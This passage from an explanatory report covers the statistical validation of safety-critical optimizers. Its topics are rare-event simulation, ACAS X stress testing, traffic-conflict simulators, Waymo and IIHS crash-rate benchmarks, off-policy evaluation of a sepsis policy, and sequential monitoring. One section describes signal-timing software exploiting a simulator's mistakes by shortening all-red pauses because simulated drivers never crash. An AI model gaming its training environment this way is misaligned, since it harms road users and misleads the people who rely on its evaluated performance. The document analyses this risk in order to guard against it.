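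The researchers checked the method against 234 million plain runs. The crash rate in the dangerous traffic was 3.21 per 1,000 runs, but after weighting it agreed with the plain rate of 1.58 per 10 million runs. They also compared crash types, impact speeds and near misses. However, the plain runs would have produced only about 37 crashes, so the plain rate has a standard error of about 16%, and there is even less data for each type of crash.

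Feng and colleagues also put a real car on two test tracks, where it drove among virtual vehicles, and reported that testing in simulation and on the tracks was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. They call their estimates unbiased, meaning the estimates have the same average as plain runs of the traffic model. They argue that this model represents the real world because they built it from recorded driving, but the experiment didn't test that claim against real crash rates.

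More recent work tries to make such methods routine and their results easier to certify. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues that MIT Press scheduled for November 2026, covers failure search, probability estimation, formal methods and runtime monitoring. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a procedure that finds the likely failure region, concentrates tests there, and certifies an upper limit on the failure probability. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) start from recorded driving and choose test cases that are representative of it but also include high-risk situations.

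### An aircraft system tested on simulated encounters

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots of a possible mid-air collision and advise them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to succeed TCAS, which uses rules that engineers wrote by hand. For ACAS X, engineers instead described how aircraft tend to move and set a penalty for each bad result, including unnecessary alerts. A computer then calculated the best advice for every situation by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the possible results. In flight, the system looks up the advice in the resulting table.

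Mid-air collisions are too rare to count, so testers used near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. To simulate them, they needed realistic encounters. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built encounter models from American radar records. Such a model draws the altitudes, speeds and positions of two aircraft, then how each one turns, climbs and accelerates from second to second. The testers run each encounter with and without the system and calculate

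risk ratio = probability of a near collision with the system / probability without it

The optimization used a simpler model of aircraft movement than these tests did. Advice that worked only because of the simplifications could therefore fail in testing, before anyone relied on it. The city could do the same by training its software in one traffic simulator and testing it in another with different driver models.

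Random encounters produced few failures to study, so *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) used a search to find near collisions in simulations of a prototype. The search found them more often than random simulation did, and the ones it found were more likely to occur. In several, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after the system issued its advice but before the pilots responded, so the advice no longer suited their positions. The study also covered encounters with three aircraft, where avoiding one can mean approaching another.

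A later version of the method searched for encounters in which one system failed and another did not, which helps engineers find where a new system is worse than the one it replaces. A city could use it to look for traffic conditions in which the new timings cause a crash and the old ones don't. Corso and colleagues report that researchers have used the cross-entropy method to estimate how often collision-avoidance systems fail. This method runs a batch of simulations, fits a new sampling distribution to the most dangerous of them, and repeats until failures are common enough to measure.

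### Checking simulated conflicts against crashes

More runs reduce sampling error but not model error. If drivers in the red-light example run the light once in 1,000 cycles in the simulator but once in 500 in reality, the simulator's estimate will settle at half the true rate, no matter how many runs there are. A tester can find this error only by comparing the simulator with the real world.

The Federal Highway Administration's 2008 report *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, which contains the best-known comparison for traffic signals, describes a program that counts conflicts in simulated traffic. Researchers simulated the morning peak at 83 intersections with signals in British Columbia and compared the conflicts with crashes from insurance claims. The R² between conflicts and crashes was 0.41. The rank correlation was 0.463, where 1 would mean that conflicts and crashes put the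 intersections in the same order.

A model based on daily traffic volume alone had an R² of 0.68. The comparison somewhat favored the traffic-volume model, because the volumes covered the whole day and the simulation covered only the morning peak. But traffic counts were much cheaper to obtain, and the simulated conflicts had not been shown to add any predictive value.

The simulation under-represented conflicts between vehicles on crossing paths, the only type without a significant correlation with crashes. In the city's example, these conflicts rose while the total fell, so a simulator with the same weakness could miss most of the harm.

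For the Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008), researchers also modelled five intersections in four commercial or academic simulators. The captions give the number of conflicts in the morning peak hour.

| Intersection | VISSIM | AIMSUN | Paramics | TEXAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 271 | 427 | 2,178 |
| 2 | 181 | 997 | 565 | 2,242 |
| 3 | 59 | 128 | 46 | 138 |
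| 4 | 78 | 143 | 45 | 206 |
| 5 | 185 | 558 | 352 | 1,972 |

At the first intersection, the highest count is more than 25 times the lowest, so none of these counts can be used to estimate real conflicts without further evidence. But all four simulators rank intersections 1, 2 and 5 above 3 and 4, which may be enough for some decisions. The U.S. Department of Transportation argues that simulated measures don't need to match crash numbers if they rank different designs correctly.

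However, the simulators sometimes got even the order of designs wrong. In one of the project's comparisons, a roundabout with heavy traffic had 134 simulated conflicts and an ordinary intersection had 93, while standard crash-prediction equations gave 1.3 crashes for the roundabout and 4.1 for the intersection. In all four simulators, vehicles also sometimes drove through each other. The developers of VISSIM and TEXAS revised their models in response to the findings, so the exact figures may not apply to current versions. *Validation of the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model for Assessment of Intersection Safety* (Vasconcelos, Neto and colleagues) describes later experience with the method as limited and mixed.

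### Simulated drivers that learned from real ones

Newer simulators replace hand-written driving rules with models trained on recorded traffic. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) compared the two approaches at five intersections in Leeds, using a standard rule-based model with its default settings and a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. They simulated an hour at each intersection five times, fitted an extreme-value model to the conflicts, and compared the predicted crash rates with three years of police records.

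The rule-based conflicts gave invalid or zero predictions at every intersection. Earlier studies had used the same rule-based driver model successfully, but only after adjusting it to recordings from the intersections they studied, which a city can't make for a design it hasn't built. With the learned drivers, when the researchers fitted each repeat separately and averaged the results, the predictions for all five intersections fell within the 95% interval of the actual crash rate. When they combined the repeats before fitting, three of the five predictions fell within it.

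This result is promising, but the test was easy to pass. The actual rates ranged from 0.33 to 2.67 crashes a year, and the intervals were wide because there were so few crashes. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every intersection would also have been right five times out of five. With separate fitting, the learned model's average error was 0.61 crashes a year. The average error would have been 0.83 for guessing 1.5 everywhere, 0.53 for guessing 1 and 1.13 for guessing zero. Researchers would need many more sites, or sites with more crashes, to show that the simulator distinguishes safe intersections from dangerous ones.

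Counting the learned drivers' own crashes gave much worse estimates. The count implied no crashes a year at two intersections, 1,752 at a third and 47,304 at a fourth, where the police had recorded 2.67. Liu, Prato and Markkula attribute this to the training data, which contained many near misses but few or no crashes. Importance sampling and subset simulation can't correct this error, because they would only estimate the simulator's crash rate more efficiently, and that rate would still be wrong by a factor of thousands.

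The learned simulator is also slow, taking about 10 hours to simulate one hour. At that speed, the plain simulation of fatal crashes that took five weeks in the earlier example would take 100 years. Efficient sampling will therefore matter more as simulators become more realistic.

### Replaying fatal crashes

Developers can start from real crashes instead of inventing dangerous situations. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs 72 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was running its cars. It replays them with Waymo's software in place of one of the original drivers.

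The software avoided all the collisions when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash. When it replaced the driver who had to respond, it avoided 82% and reduced the severity of another 10%. In most of the remaining cases, another vehicle hit the software-driven car from behind.

Every case in these tests was a crash that killed someone, so the tests use the true outcome in a way that simulated conflicts can't. The 82% is a more demanding result than the one for crashes the car's driver initiated. Many people initiate fatal crashes by speeding, drinking or ignoring a signal, and software that does none of these avoids such crashes without any skill in an emergency. The reconstructions depend on assumptions about what the other people would have done if the car had behaved differently.

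Replaying human crashes can't reveal crashes that only the software would cause. Its crash rate is

new rate = old rate × (1 − share avoided) + rate of new crashes

The reconstructions estimate the share of past failures avoided, but not the number of new failures introduced. Similarly, a city that replayed its past crashes under new signal timings might find that the timings would have prevented half of them. The replay would not show how many new crashes would happen because longer waits led more pedestrians to cross on red.

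### Optimizing against the simulator's mistakes

A simulator with a known error may still be good enough for comparing two human-made designs. Training an optimizer in it is riskier, because a search tends to find a simulator's mistakes just as it finds a proxy's. In the Leeds study, the rule-based drivers never crashed, because their rules kept them at a safe distance. Suppose the city's software trained with such drivers and could shorten the pause in which every approach shows red. Shorter pauses would reduce delay, and no simulated driver would ever enter late and cause a collision, so the software would cut the pause as far as the city allowed.

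The city can put a lower limit on the pause, but such limits only prevent mistakes it has already thought of. To catch others, it should check the simulator against real traffic when timings change. Before training, the city can simulate several past retimings and check whether each predicted change in conflicts matches the change on the road. After training, it can run the chosen plan at a few junctions and compare video with the simulator's predictions for each type of conflict. If the simulator was accurate under the old timings but is wrong under the new ones, the software may have exploited an error in the simulator.

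### Evaluating a new policy from old records

Hospitals often have no simulator realistic enough to test a treatment policy, but they have records of what doctors did and what happened next. Researchers can apply importance sampling to these records. The doctors' decisions play the part of the sampling distribution, and patients whose treatment resembled the new policy get more weight:

weight of a patient = product over all decisions of [probability under the new policy / probability under the doctors]

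The weighted average outcome then estimates how patients would have done under the new policy. This estimate is correct only if the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes.

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2018). For patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the system recommended one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure every four hours. It learned from about 17,000 patients in one American database and was tested on another. By reweighting the records, the researchers estimated that its policy would do better than the doctors had. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses happened to match its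 recommendations.

Gottesman and colleagues criticised this kind of evaluation the same year in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. If the new policy always recommends one specific dose, a patient who received any other dose at any step gets a weight of zero. The table shows how few records keep a nonzero weight if each patient has 18 decisions (three days of treatment) and each decision matches the new policy independently of the others.

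| Chance that a doctor's decision matches the policy | Share of patients who match throughout | Patients left out of 17,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | about 6,800 |
| 80% | 1.8% | about 300 |
| 60% | 0.01% | about 2 |
| 50% | 0.0004% | probably none |

The remaining patients also have unequal weights, so researchers calculate an effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). If one patient has a weight of 100 and 99 others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 4. A policy that differs more from what doctors already do leaves fewer patients to judge it by.

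The matching patients may also be unusual. If the policy recommends little treatment, they will mainly be people whom doctors considered mildly ill, many of whom would have survived anyway. Doctors see things that the database leaves out, such as how a patient looks, and reweighting can't adjust for those. The matching patients provide even less evidence about rarer outcomes. In the hospital network described earlier, where 1 patient in 1,000 dies of the disease, 300 matching patients would probably include no deaths.

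Later researchers have made these evaluations easier to check. Gottesman and colleagues (2020) proposed a method that identifies the few recorded decisions that most influence an estimate, so that doctors can judge whether those records are sound. Festor and colleagues (2022) defined four kinds of dangerous dosing in advance and counted how often the AI Clinician recommended them. This count requires no matching patients because it is based on the recommendations rather than their results. However, it covers only the dangers that someone has listed.

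*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning for a narrower decision, when to start one drug, vasopressin. Narrowing the decision leaves fewer ways for doctors to depart from the learned rule, so far more patients have treatment that matches it. Patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81. The study was still observational, so the difference may partly reflect which patients received the drug early, and only a randomised trial can settle that.

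The city may find old records more useful than the hospital would, because whether a crash happens probably depends on the last few signal cycles, not on three days of decisions. Suppose the old controller had chosen at random between two safe green times in each cycle, and the new plan always used one of them. If only the last three cycles matter, the cycles before one past crash in eight would match the new plan. That is about 50 of the 400 injury crashes in a year, enough to estimate the new rate to within about 14%. Fixed timings don't vary this way, so the city would have to start varying them at least a year before it wanted the answer.

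## Measuring the true outcome after deployment

Once an optimizer is in use, a validator can compare true outcomes with the benchmark as they accumulate. How much the validator can learn from them depends heavily on what was recorded before release. An analyst who chooses the benchmark after seeing the crashes can often find one that makes the system look good. Analysts also cannot separate the results of different software versions unless someone logged exposure for each version.

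### Deciding in advance what to count

A measurement plan states which events count, who classifies them, what the benchmark is, and how much exposure each outcome needs before anyone analyses it. The power formulas given earlier give the required exposure. Waymo describes a similar routine, in which it publishes a benchmark, analyses an outcome once a power calculation suggests that a difference would be detectable, and then publishes the result. For example, *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) sets out benchmark human crash rates on freeways for later assessments.

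Even so, Waymo's measurements changed along the way. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) lists several changes:

- In October 2024 it began to count injuries of unknown severity, and to adjust the benchmark for where in each city its cars drive.
- In June 2025 it took police-reported crashes off its website, though not out of the download files, because Californian police records miss many crashes that only damage property.
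- In September 2025 it announced the end of its comparison for crashes with any damage at all. Under new federal rules, companies no longer had to report some crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, but still had to report them if the driverless car hit something. No human benchmark follows that rule.

These are sensible reasons, and the new injury definition could only raise Waymo's own count. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a change was made on principle or because it was convenient. In Phoenix, Waymo's figures imply about 9.5 expected serious crashes both through March 2026 and through June, although the cars drove another 11.6 million miles there between those dates. The extra driving should have raised that number, so the benchmark probably changed. The best safeguard is to publish the old and new versions side by side for at least one release.

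The benchmark should also cover the same period as the optimizer. Human drivers' police-reported crashes per mile rose by 32% in the Phoenix area between 2022 and 2024 and fell by 20% around San Francisco. By 2024, a benchmark fixed at 2022 levels would have been too low for Phoenix and too high for San Francisco.

The validator has to match each event to the version of the optimizer that made the decision, which may have been replaced by the time the event occurs. If a hospital's software decides in 2027 how closely to monitor a patient, and the patient dies in 2031, the death should be counted in the 2027 version's results. The hospital can do this only if it stored the version number with the decision.

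### Three serious crashes where people would have had fifty

Waymo counts a crash as "serious injury or worse" if the police report records that anyone involved, inside or outside its car, died or had an incapacitating injury. Through June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer of these crashes than the benchmark over 271.3 million driverless miles.

The figures through March 2026 are convenient for working out the uncertainty. Over 220.6 million miles, Waymo reported a reduction of 94%, or 47 crashes. That implies about 50 expected crashes and 3 observed ones. An exact Poisson interval asks which true averages could plausibly have produced a count of 3:

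- If the average were 8.77, the chance of 3 or fewer crashes would be 2.5%.
- If the average were 0.62, the chance of 3 or more would be 2.5%.

Dividing both limits by 50 gives 0.175 and 0.012, so the reduction is roughly 83% to 99%. This interval treats the 50 as exact, which is reasonable for sampling error because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities. It leaves out any error in how Waymo built the benchmark.

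It also assumes that every serious crash was counted. If three additional serious crashes were still listed as "unknown" for lack of a police report, the reduction would be 88%, with an interval from 74% to 96%, which is still very large.

Reporting also adds a delay. Waymo published its March figures on 24 June (*From the road*, 2026) and its June figures on 24 September (Waymo, 2026). Readers therefore wait about three months even for an outcome that happens on the same day as its cause.

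### Why there is no separate figure for deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes. We can check this using the insurers' study described below. Human drivers in the same cities had about 4,900 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, they would have had about 5 over the 220.6 million miles Waymo drove. With a 95% interval, Waymo could have shown an improvement only if it had no involvements in fatal crashes. If its cars prevented 80% of fatal crashes, the chance of having none would be 38%.

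At about 330 million miles, 7 fatal crashes would be expected, and the chance of detecting an 80% reduction would rise to about 82%. Waymo added 51 million miles between March and June 2026 and at that pace would pass 330 million in the autumn.

In the meantime, Waymo's combined count of deaths and serious injuries wouldn't improve if a system turned serious injuries into deaths, whereas a count of serious injuries alone would. But a change in deaths could still be hard to see in the combined count, because serious injuries are more common.

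In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo calculated benchmark fatal crash rates for 50 American urban areas. The rate in Memphis was 7.5 times the rate in Boston. Because the researchers published these rates before Waymo's cars had driven enough to be tested against them, they will find it harder to pick a flattering comparison later.

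### What the insurers' institute found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, published its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, from all companies testing or running self-driving cars. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter of these, mostly because they happened off public roads, a person was driving, or there was no real crash.

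The researchers then read the remaining 736 descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 and counted both, which biases the comparison against the driverless cars. Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel. Those cars drove about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This is a 68% reduction, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

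The result varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and, according to IIHS, 4% more in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes, and its exact confidence interval runs from 87% fewer to nearly four times as many, so it provides almost no information about Austin.

| | Waymo, through June 2026 | IIHS, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
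| Driverless miles | 271 million | about 50 million |
| Main outcome | Serious injury or death | Any crash worth reporting to police |
| Crashes observed | about 3 | 64 |
| Reduction in main outcome | 95% | 68% |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction in injury crashes | 82% | 81% |

Most of the gap between 95% and 68% comes from measuring different outcomes. The two sources report nearly the same reduction in injury crashes, although one source's injury crash rates are about 2.5 times the other's for both Waymo and human drivers.

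One reason is that they handle underreporting differently. American drivers don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore divides the recorded human rate by 0.68 and counts every alleged injury in crashes involving its own cars. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Teoh and colleagues leave the human records alone and instead remove the minor Waymo crashes that a person would probably not have reported. Waymo makes no correction for serious injuries, so its 95% figure for those doesn't depend on the 32% estimate.

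The IIHS method relies on judgement, and the researchers' check of it gave mixed results. The federal data recorded police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers judged reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. They think this suggests their count of reportable crashes is, if anything, too high. But those percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they kept. If the Waymo count were too low by the same proportion, the reduction would be 64%.

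The 35% reduction in San Francisco probably understates the benefit. Human drivers there had about as many recorded injury crashes per mile as in Phoenix, but only half as many recorded crashes overall. This fits Waymo's complaint that Californian records miss minor crashes. If injury crashes made up the same share of all crashes in San Francisco as in Phoenix, the reduction would be 65%, or 47% using the share in Los Angeles. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS rates imply a 76% reduction in San Francisco.

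### Matching the place and the hour

Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles downtown. They average 2 crashes per million miles. A driverless fleet that drives 60% of its miles downtown and averages 3 looks 50% worse than the human drivers. But human drivers with the fleet's mix of miles would average 4, so the fleet is 25% better.

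Waymo makes this adjustment by dividing each city into small areas and weighting the human crash rate in each area by the miles Waymo drove there. Teoh and colleagues used one rate for each urban area. This difference probably explains much of the gap between Waymo's San Francisco benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and their benchmark of 1.27. The correction for underreporting accounts for a factor of only about 1.5.

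Crash rates also vary with time of day. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues combined crash records with hourly traffic volumes. They found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. at weekends were 2.7 to 6.2 times the overall average. The share of driving done overnight is four times as large for Waymo as for people, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal*. Human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and hours would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average. Waymo had 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than this matched benchmark over 127 million miles (interval 78% to 100%).

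Such an adjustment could change whether a system with a modest effect appears safer than average. A fleet that crashed 25% more often than the average driver would have 17% fewer crashes than a benchmark set 1.5 times as high. Waymo's result is too large to be reversed this way. Dividing the 50 expected crashes by 1.71 would leave 29, and 3 crashes would still be 90% fewer.

Matching by hour also makes the human drivers in the comparison worse, because more of them are tired or drunk at night. Of the 359 injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided over those 127 million miles, 53% were between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. The comparison shows what happens when Waymo replaces the people who actually drive at those hours, not whether it drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover, so it can't calculate their crash rate. Teoh and colleagues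 consider both comparisons legitimate.

### Counting vehicles and empty seats

A fair comparison also needs the same unit on both sides. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them, yet it looks twice as dangerous when compared with one crash per 200 miles.

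In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Waymo and IIHS both use the vehicle rate, so comparing Waymo's rate with a published rate of crashes per mile would underestimate Waymo's advantage.

Empty cars bias the comparison in Waymo's favour. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) measured this effect across driverless operators, using crashes that involved an airbag deployment, a tow or at least a moderate injury. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only occupied cars, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the original gap.

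Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that it also had 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed. This is good evidence that empty seats don't explain most of the reduction. An empty car is also a benefit if it replaces an occupied one, though if it makes an extra trip, it exposes everyone else on the road to more risk. At Waymo's rate of injury crashes, however, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

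### Old software, missing roads and company data

Waymo's headline figures combine every software version since 2020. The company argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers have long pooled products when studying safety features such as automatic braking.

The first argument is true, but pooling can hide a bad update. Suppose an update in April 2026 had made Waymo's cars as dangerous as human drivers. Over the next month, about 17 million miles, they would have had around 4 serious crashes. The total would have risen from 3 to 7, compared with 54 expected, and the overall reduction would still have been 87%.

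Comparing Waymo's successive data releases gives a rough check on its recent software. For driving through December 2025, Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes, which implies 3 crashes against 38 expected. By June 2026 the expected number had risen to 58, but the observed number was still 3. So about 20 serious crashes were expected in the first half of 2026 and none were recorded, which suggests a reduction of at least 82% for the software used in those months. Outstanding police reports could change this, and several versions may have run in that time. If Waymo published mileage and crashes for each version, outsiders could calculate the reduction for each one.

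The published comparisons also exclude freeways, where Waymo says its mileage is still too small, and the cities in them have almost no snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample were on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage for each speed limit, nobody can tell how much of the lower crash rate is due to slower streets. The results therefore apply only to the kind of driving Waymo has done, and a new type of road needs its own benchmark and crash count.

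Both studies also depend on Waymo's data. IIHS did its own analysis, but it used mileage that Waymo volunteered and crash descriptions that the companies wrote. Jang used a language model to classify the same kind of descriptions. Of 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had done the striking, the model classified only 7 that way, because it tended to follow the company's account. It also classified 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment as not worth reporting, because the descriptions never mentioned the airbag.

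Companies face federal penalties for hiding crashes, and police reports provide an outside check on serious ones. Insurance claims provide another check because the injured party files them. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied 25 million miles of driving by Waymo's cars and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers, and 90% fewer than for human drivers of recent car models.

IIHS was more critical of the federal reporting system than of Waymo. Its president said the system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Companies must report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to make companies report monthly mileage by place and by who or what was driving, to keep one clearly marked record per crash, and to use the same injury scale as the police.

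### Junctions that would have improved anyway

The effect of changes to roads and signals is also hard to measure because cities tend to make them where there have recently been many crashes. Some of those places are dangerous, but others were just unlucky and will probably have fewer crashes next year even if nobody touches them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Evaluators who simply compare crashes before and after a change will attribute the whole fall to it.

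The red-light camera study corrected for this with empirical Bayes. The method combines a junction's own record with the average for similar junctions to estimate its crashes without the change:

expected crashes = w × average for similar junctions + (1 − w) × crashes observed before

w = 1 / (1 + k × average for similar junctions)

The average covers the same length of time as the record. The number k measures how much similar junctions truly differ from one another, and is estimated by fitting a negative binomial model to their crashes. If they hardly differ, k is near zero and w is near 1, so the estimate relies on the group. The more they differ, the more weight the junction's own record gets.

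Suppose the city's software retimes a junction that had 12 injury crashes in three years. Similar junctions average 6 in that time, and k is 0.25. Then

w = 1 / (1 + 0.25 × 6) = 0.4

expected crashes = 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 12 = 9.6

In the three years after the change, the junction has 9 injury crashes. Comparing this with 12 suggests a 25% reduction, but comparing it with the corrected expected number, 9.6, suggests a reduction of about 6%. That is far too small to distinguish from chance at one junction, so the city would add up the observed and expected numbers over many junctions. It would also scale the expected number for any change in traffic.

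The Federal Highway Administration's *The Application of an Improved Accident Analysis Method for Highway Safety Evaluations* (1994) compared two estimates of the effect of new traffic signals at 13 Minnesota intersections. A conventional comparison with 79 similar intersections gave a 38% reduction in injury crashes, with an interval from 13% to 56%. An empirical Bayes method gave a 23% reduction, with an interval from a 43% reduction to a 5% increase, which includes the possibility of no effect.

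The correction's accuracy depends on how similar the comparison junctions really are. The researchers roughly estimate that only 14% of the 79 junctions had enough crashes to justify a signal on that basis. If the comparison junctions are naturally safer than the ones engineers choose, the method predicts too few crashes and underestimates the benefit.

The city can avoid most of this by randomly choosing 100 of its 200 junctions to retime and leaving the rest alone. Luck in past years, new vehicles, bad weather and changes in police reporting would then affect both groups equally. Each group would have about 200 injury crashes a year at the old rate, so detecting a 20% reduction with 80% power would take around 17 months. Signals on the same road affect each other, so the city should randomise whole corridors, though the trial would then take somewhat longer.

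### Looking at the results more than once

People will check the results before 17 months have passed. Waymo, for example, has updated its comparison roughly every three months since September 2024. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a city tests its results ten times at equal intervals, using a 5% test each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it rises with more tests.

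Sequential monitoring sets a stricter threshold so that the total risk stays at 5%. One method keeps a running ratio of how well two explanations fit the data. To watch for a doubling of the crash rate, the city calculates

ratio = 2^(crashes observed) × e^(−crashes expected at the old rate)

Each crash doubles the ratio, and each stretch of time without one lowers it. If the rate hasn't changed, the ratio's average value stays at 1, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The city can check the ratio every day, indefinitely, and raise an alarm if it reaches 20.

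For fatal crashes, with 2 expected a year, the thresholds are:

| Years since the change | Expected fatal crashes | Alarm if tested only once | Alarm with continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 6 | 11 | 13 |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 19 |

Looking continuously requires higher thresholds, but it lets the city react to a disaster in the first year instead of waiting for a planned date. If the software doubled fatal crashes, the alarm would come after a little over four years on average, so monitoring doesn't remove the shortage of events. For injury crashes, a version of the ratio designed for a 10% rise would take about 18 months to detect the software's increase from 400 to 441 a year.

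The same method can protect against a bad software update if the old version, rather than human drivers, sets the expected number. Waymo's 3 serious crashes in 271 million miles are about 0.011 per million. Suppose it wants to know if an update has made that rate ten times worse, which would still be only about half the human rate. The ratio then uses 10 in place of 2 and falls nine times as fast:

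ratio = 10^(crashes observed) × e^(−9 × crashes expected at the old rate)

Two serious crashes within the first 16 million miles, about a month of driving, would trigger the alarm but barely change the pooled headline figure. However, the old rate is estimated from only three crashes. The true rate could plausibly be nearly three times as high, in which case the chance of a false alarm would exceed 5%. Waymo would also have to divide the 5% false-alarm allowance among its updates, as the city would among its 20 timing plans.

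Clinical trials more often plan a fixed number of looks and divide the 5% among them. Many require very strong evidence at the first look and relax the standard later. With five looks, the last can still use a threshold of about 4%. This suits outcomes that arrive late, because the early looks provide little information. For the hospital network, the expected number of deaths at each look must again include only those that should have appeared by then.

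## Deciding on release before the outcome is known

All this monitoring starts after release. The decision to release has to rest on weaker evidence, such as a simulator's estimate, some proxies and perhaps a short record on the road, and these may conflict.

### Weighing simulated miles against real ones

Suppose human drivers have 1 fatal crash per 100 million miles. A new driverless system has had 10 fatal crashes in 2,000 million simulated miles, a rate of 0.5 per 100 million, and 3 in 200 million miles on the road, a rate of 1.5. Based on the simulated miles, the system looks twice as safe as human drivers, but based on the road miles, it looks 50% more dangerous.

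A gamma-Poisson model can combine the two. It adds to the earlier Poisson model a gamma distribution, which describes what the analyst believes about the crash rate. A gamma distribution has two parameters, which here work like a count of events and an amount of exposure, and its mean is the first divided by the second. To include new evidence, the analyst adds its events to the count and its miles to the exposure. If a simulated mile is worth only a fraction w of a real one, the analyst first multiplies both simulated figures by w. With exposure in units of 100 million miles,

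estimated rate = (3 + 10w) / (2 + 20w)

| Weight of a simulated mile | Events counted | Miles counted | Estimated rate | 95% interval | Chance the rate is below 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 2,200 million | 0.59 | 0.31–0.95 | 98% |
| 1/10 | 4 | 400 million | 1.0 | 0.27–2.2 | 57% |
| 1/100 | 3.1 | 220 million | 1.41 | 0.30–3.4 | 35% |

The same data can therefore make the system look clearly safer than people, about as safe, or probably less safe. To be 95% sure that it is safer, the analyst would need a weight of about two thirds.

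The developer has to justify the weight from the simulator's past record, by comparing its predictions for earlier versions or cities with what happened there. Suppose the real rates scattered around the predictions with a standard deviation of s on a logarithmic scale. A count of 10 events has a relative variance of 1/10, and the simulator's own error adds s², so the simulation is worth about

1 / (1/10 + s²) events

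If real rates have typically been within a factor of two of the simulator's predictions (s = 0.69), the 10 simulated events count as about 1.7 events, which is a weight of 0.17. The estimated rate is then 0.87, and there is about a two in three chance that the system is safer than people. Running ten times as much simulation would raise the count only to about 2 events. A weight of two thirds would require the simulator's past predictions to have typically been within about 22% of the real rates.

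If real rates have averaged twice the simulated ones, the developer should double the simulated rate before combining it with other data, because a lower weight doesn't correct a consistent bias. Even with the simulator at full weight, doubling its rate raises the estimate from 0.59 to 1.08. The road data also give some reason to doubt the simulated rate, because if the true rate were 0.5, the chance of 3 or more crashes in 200 million miles would be only 8%.

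Few simulators have a track record of predicting fatal crashes, so a developer may have to show that the simulator predicts injuries or hard braking, then argue that it predicts deaths about as well. But two outputs of the same simulator can deserve very different weights, as with the learned drivers' near misses and crashes in the Leeds study.

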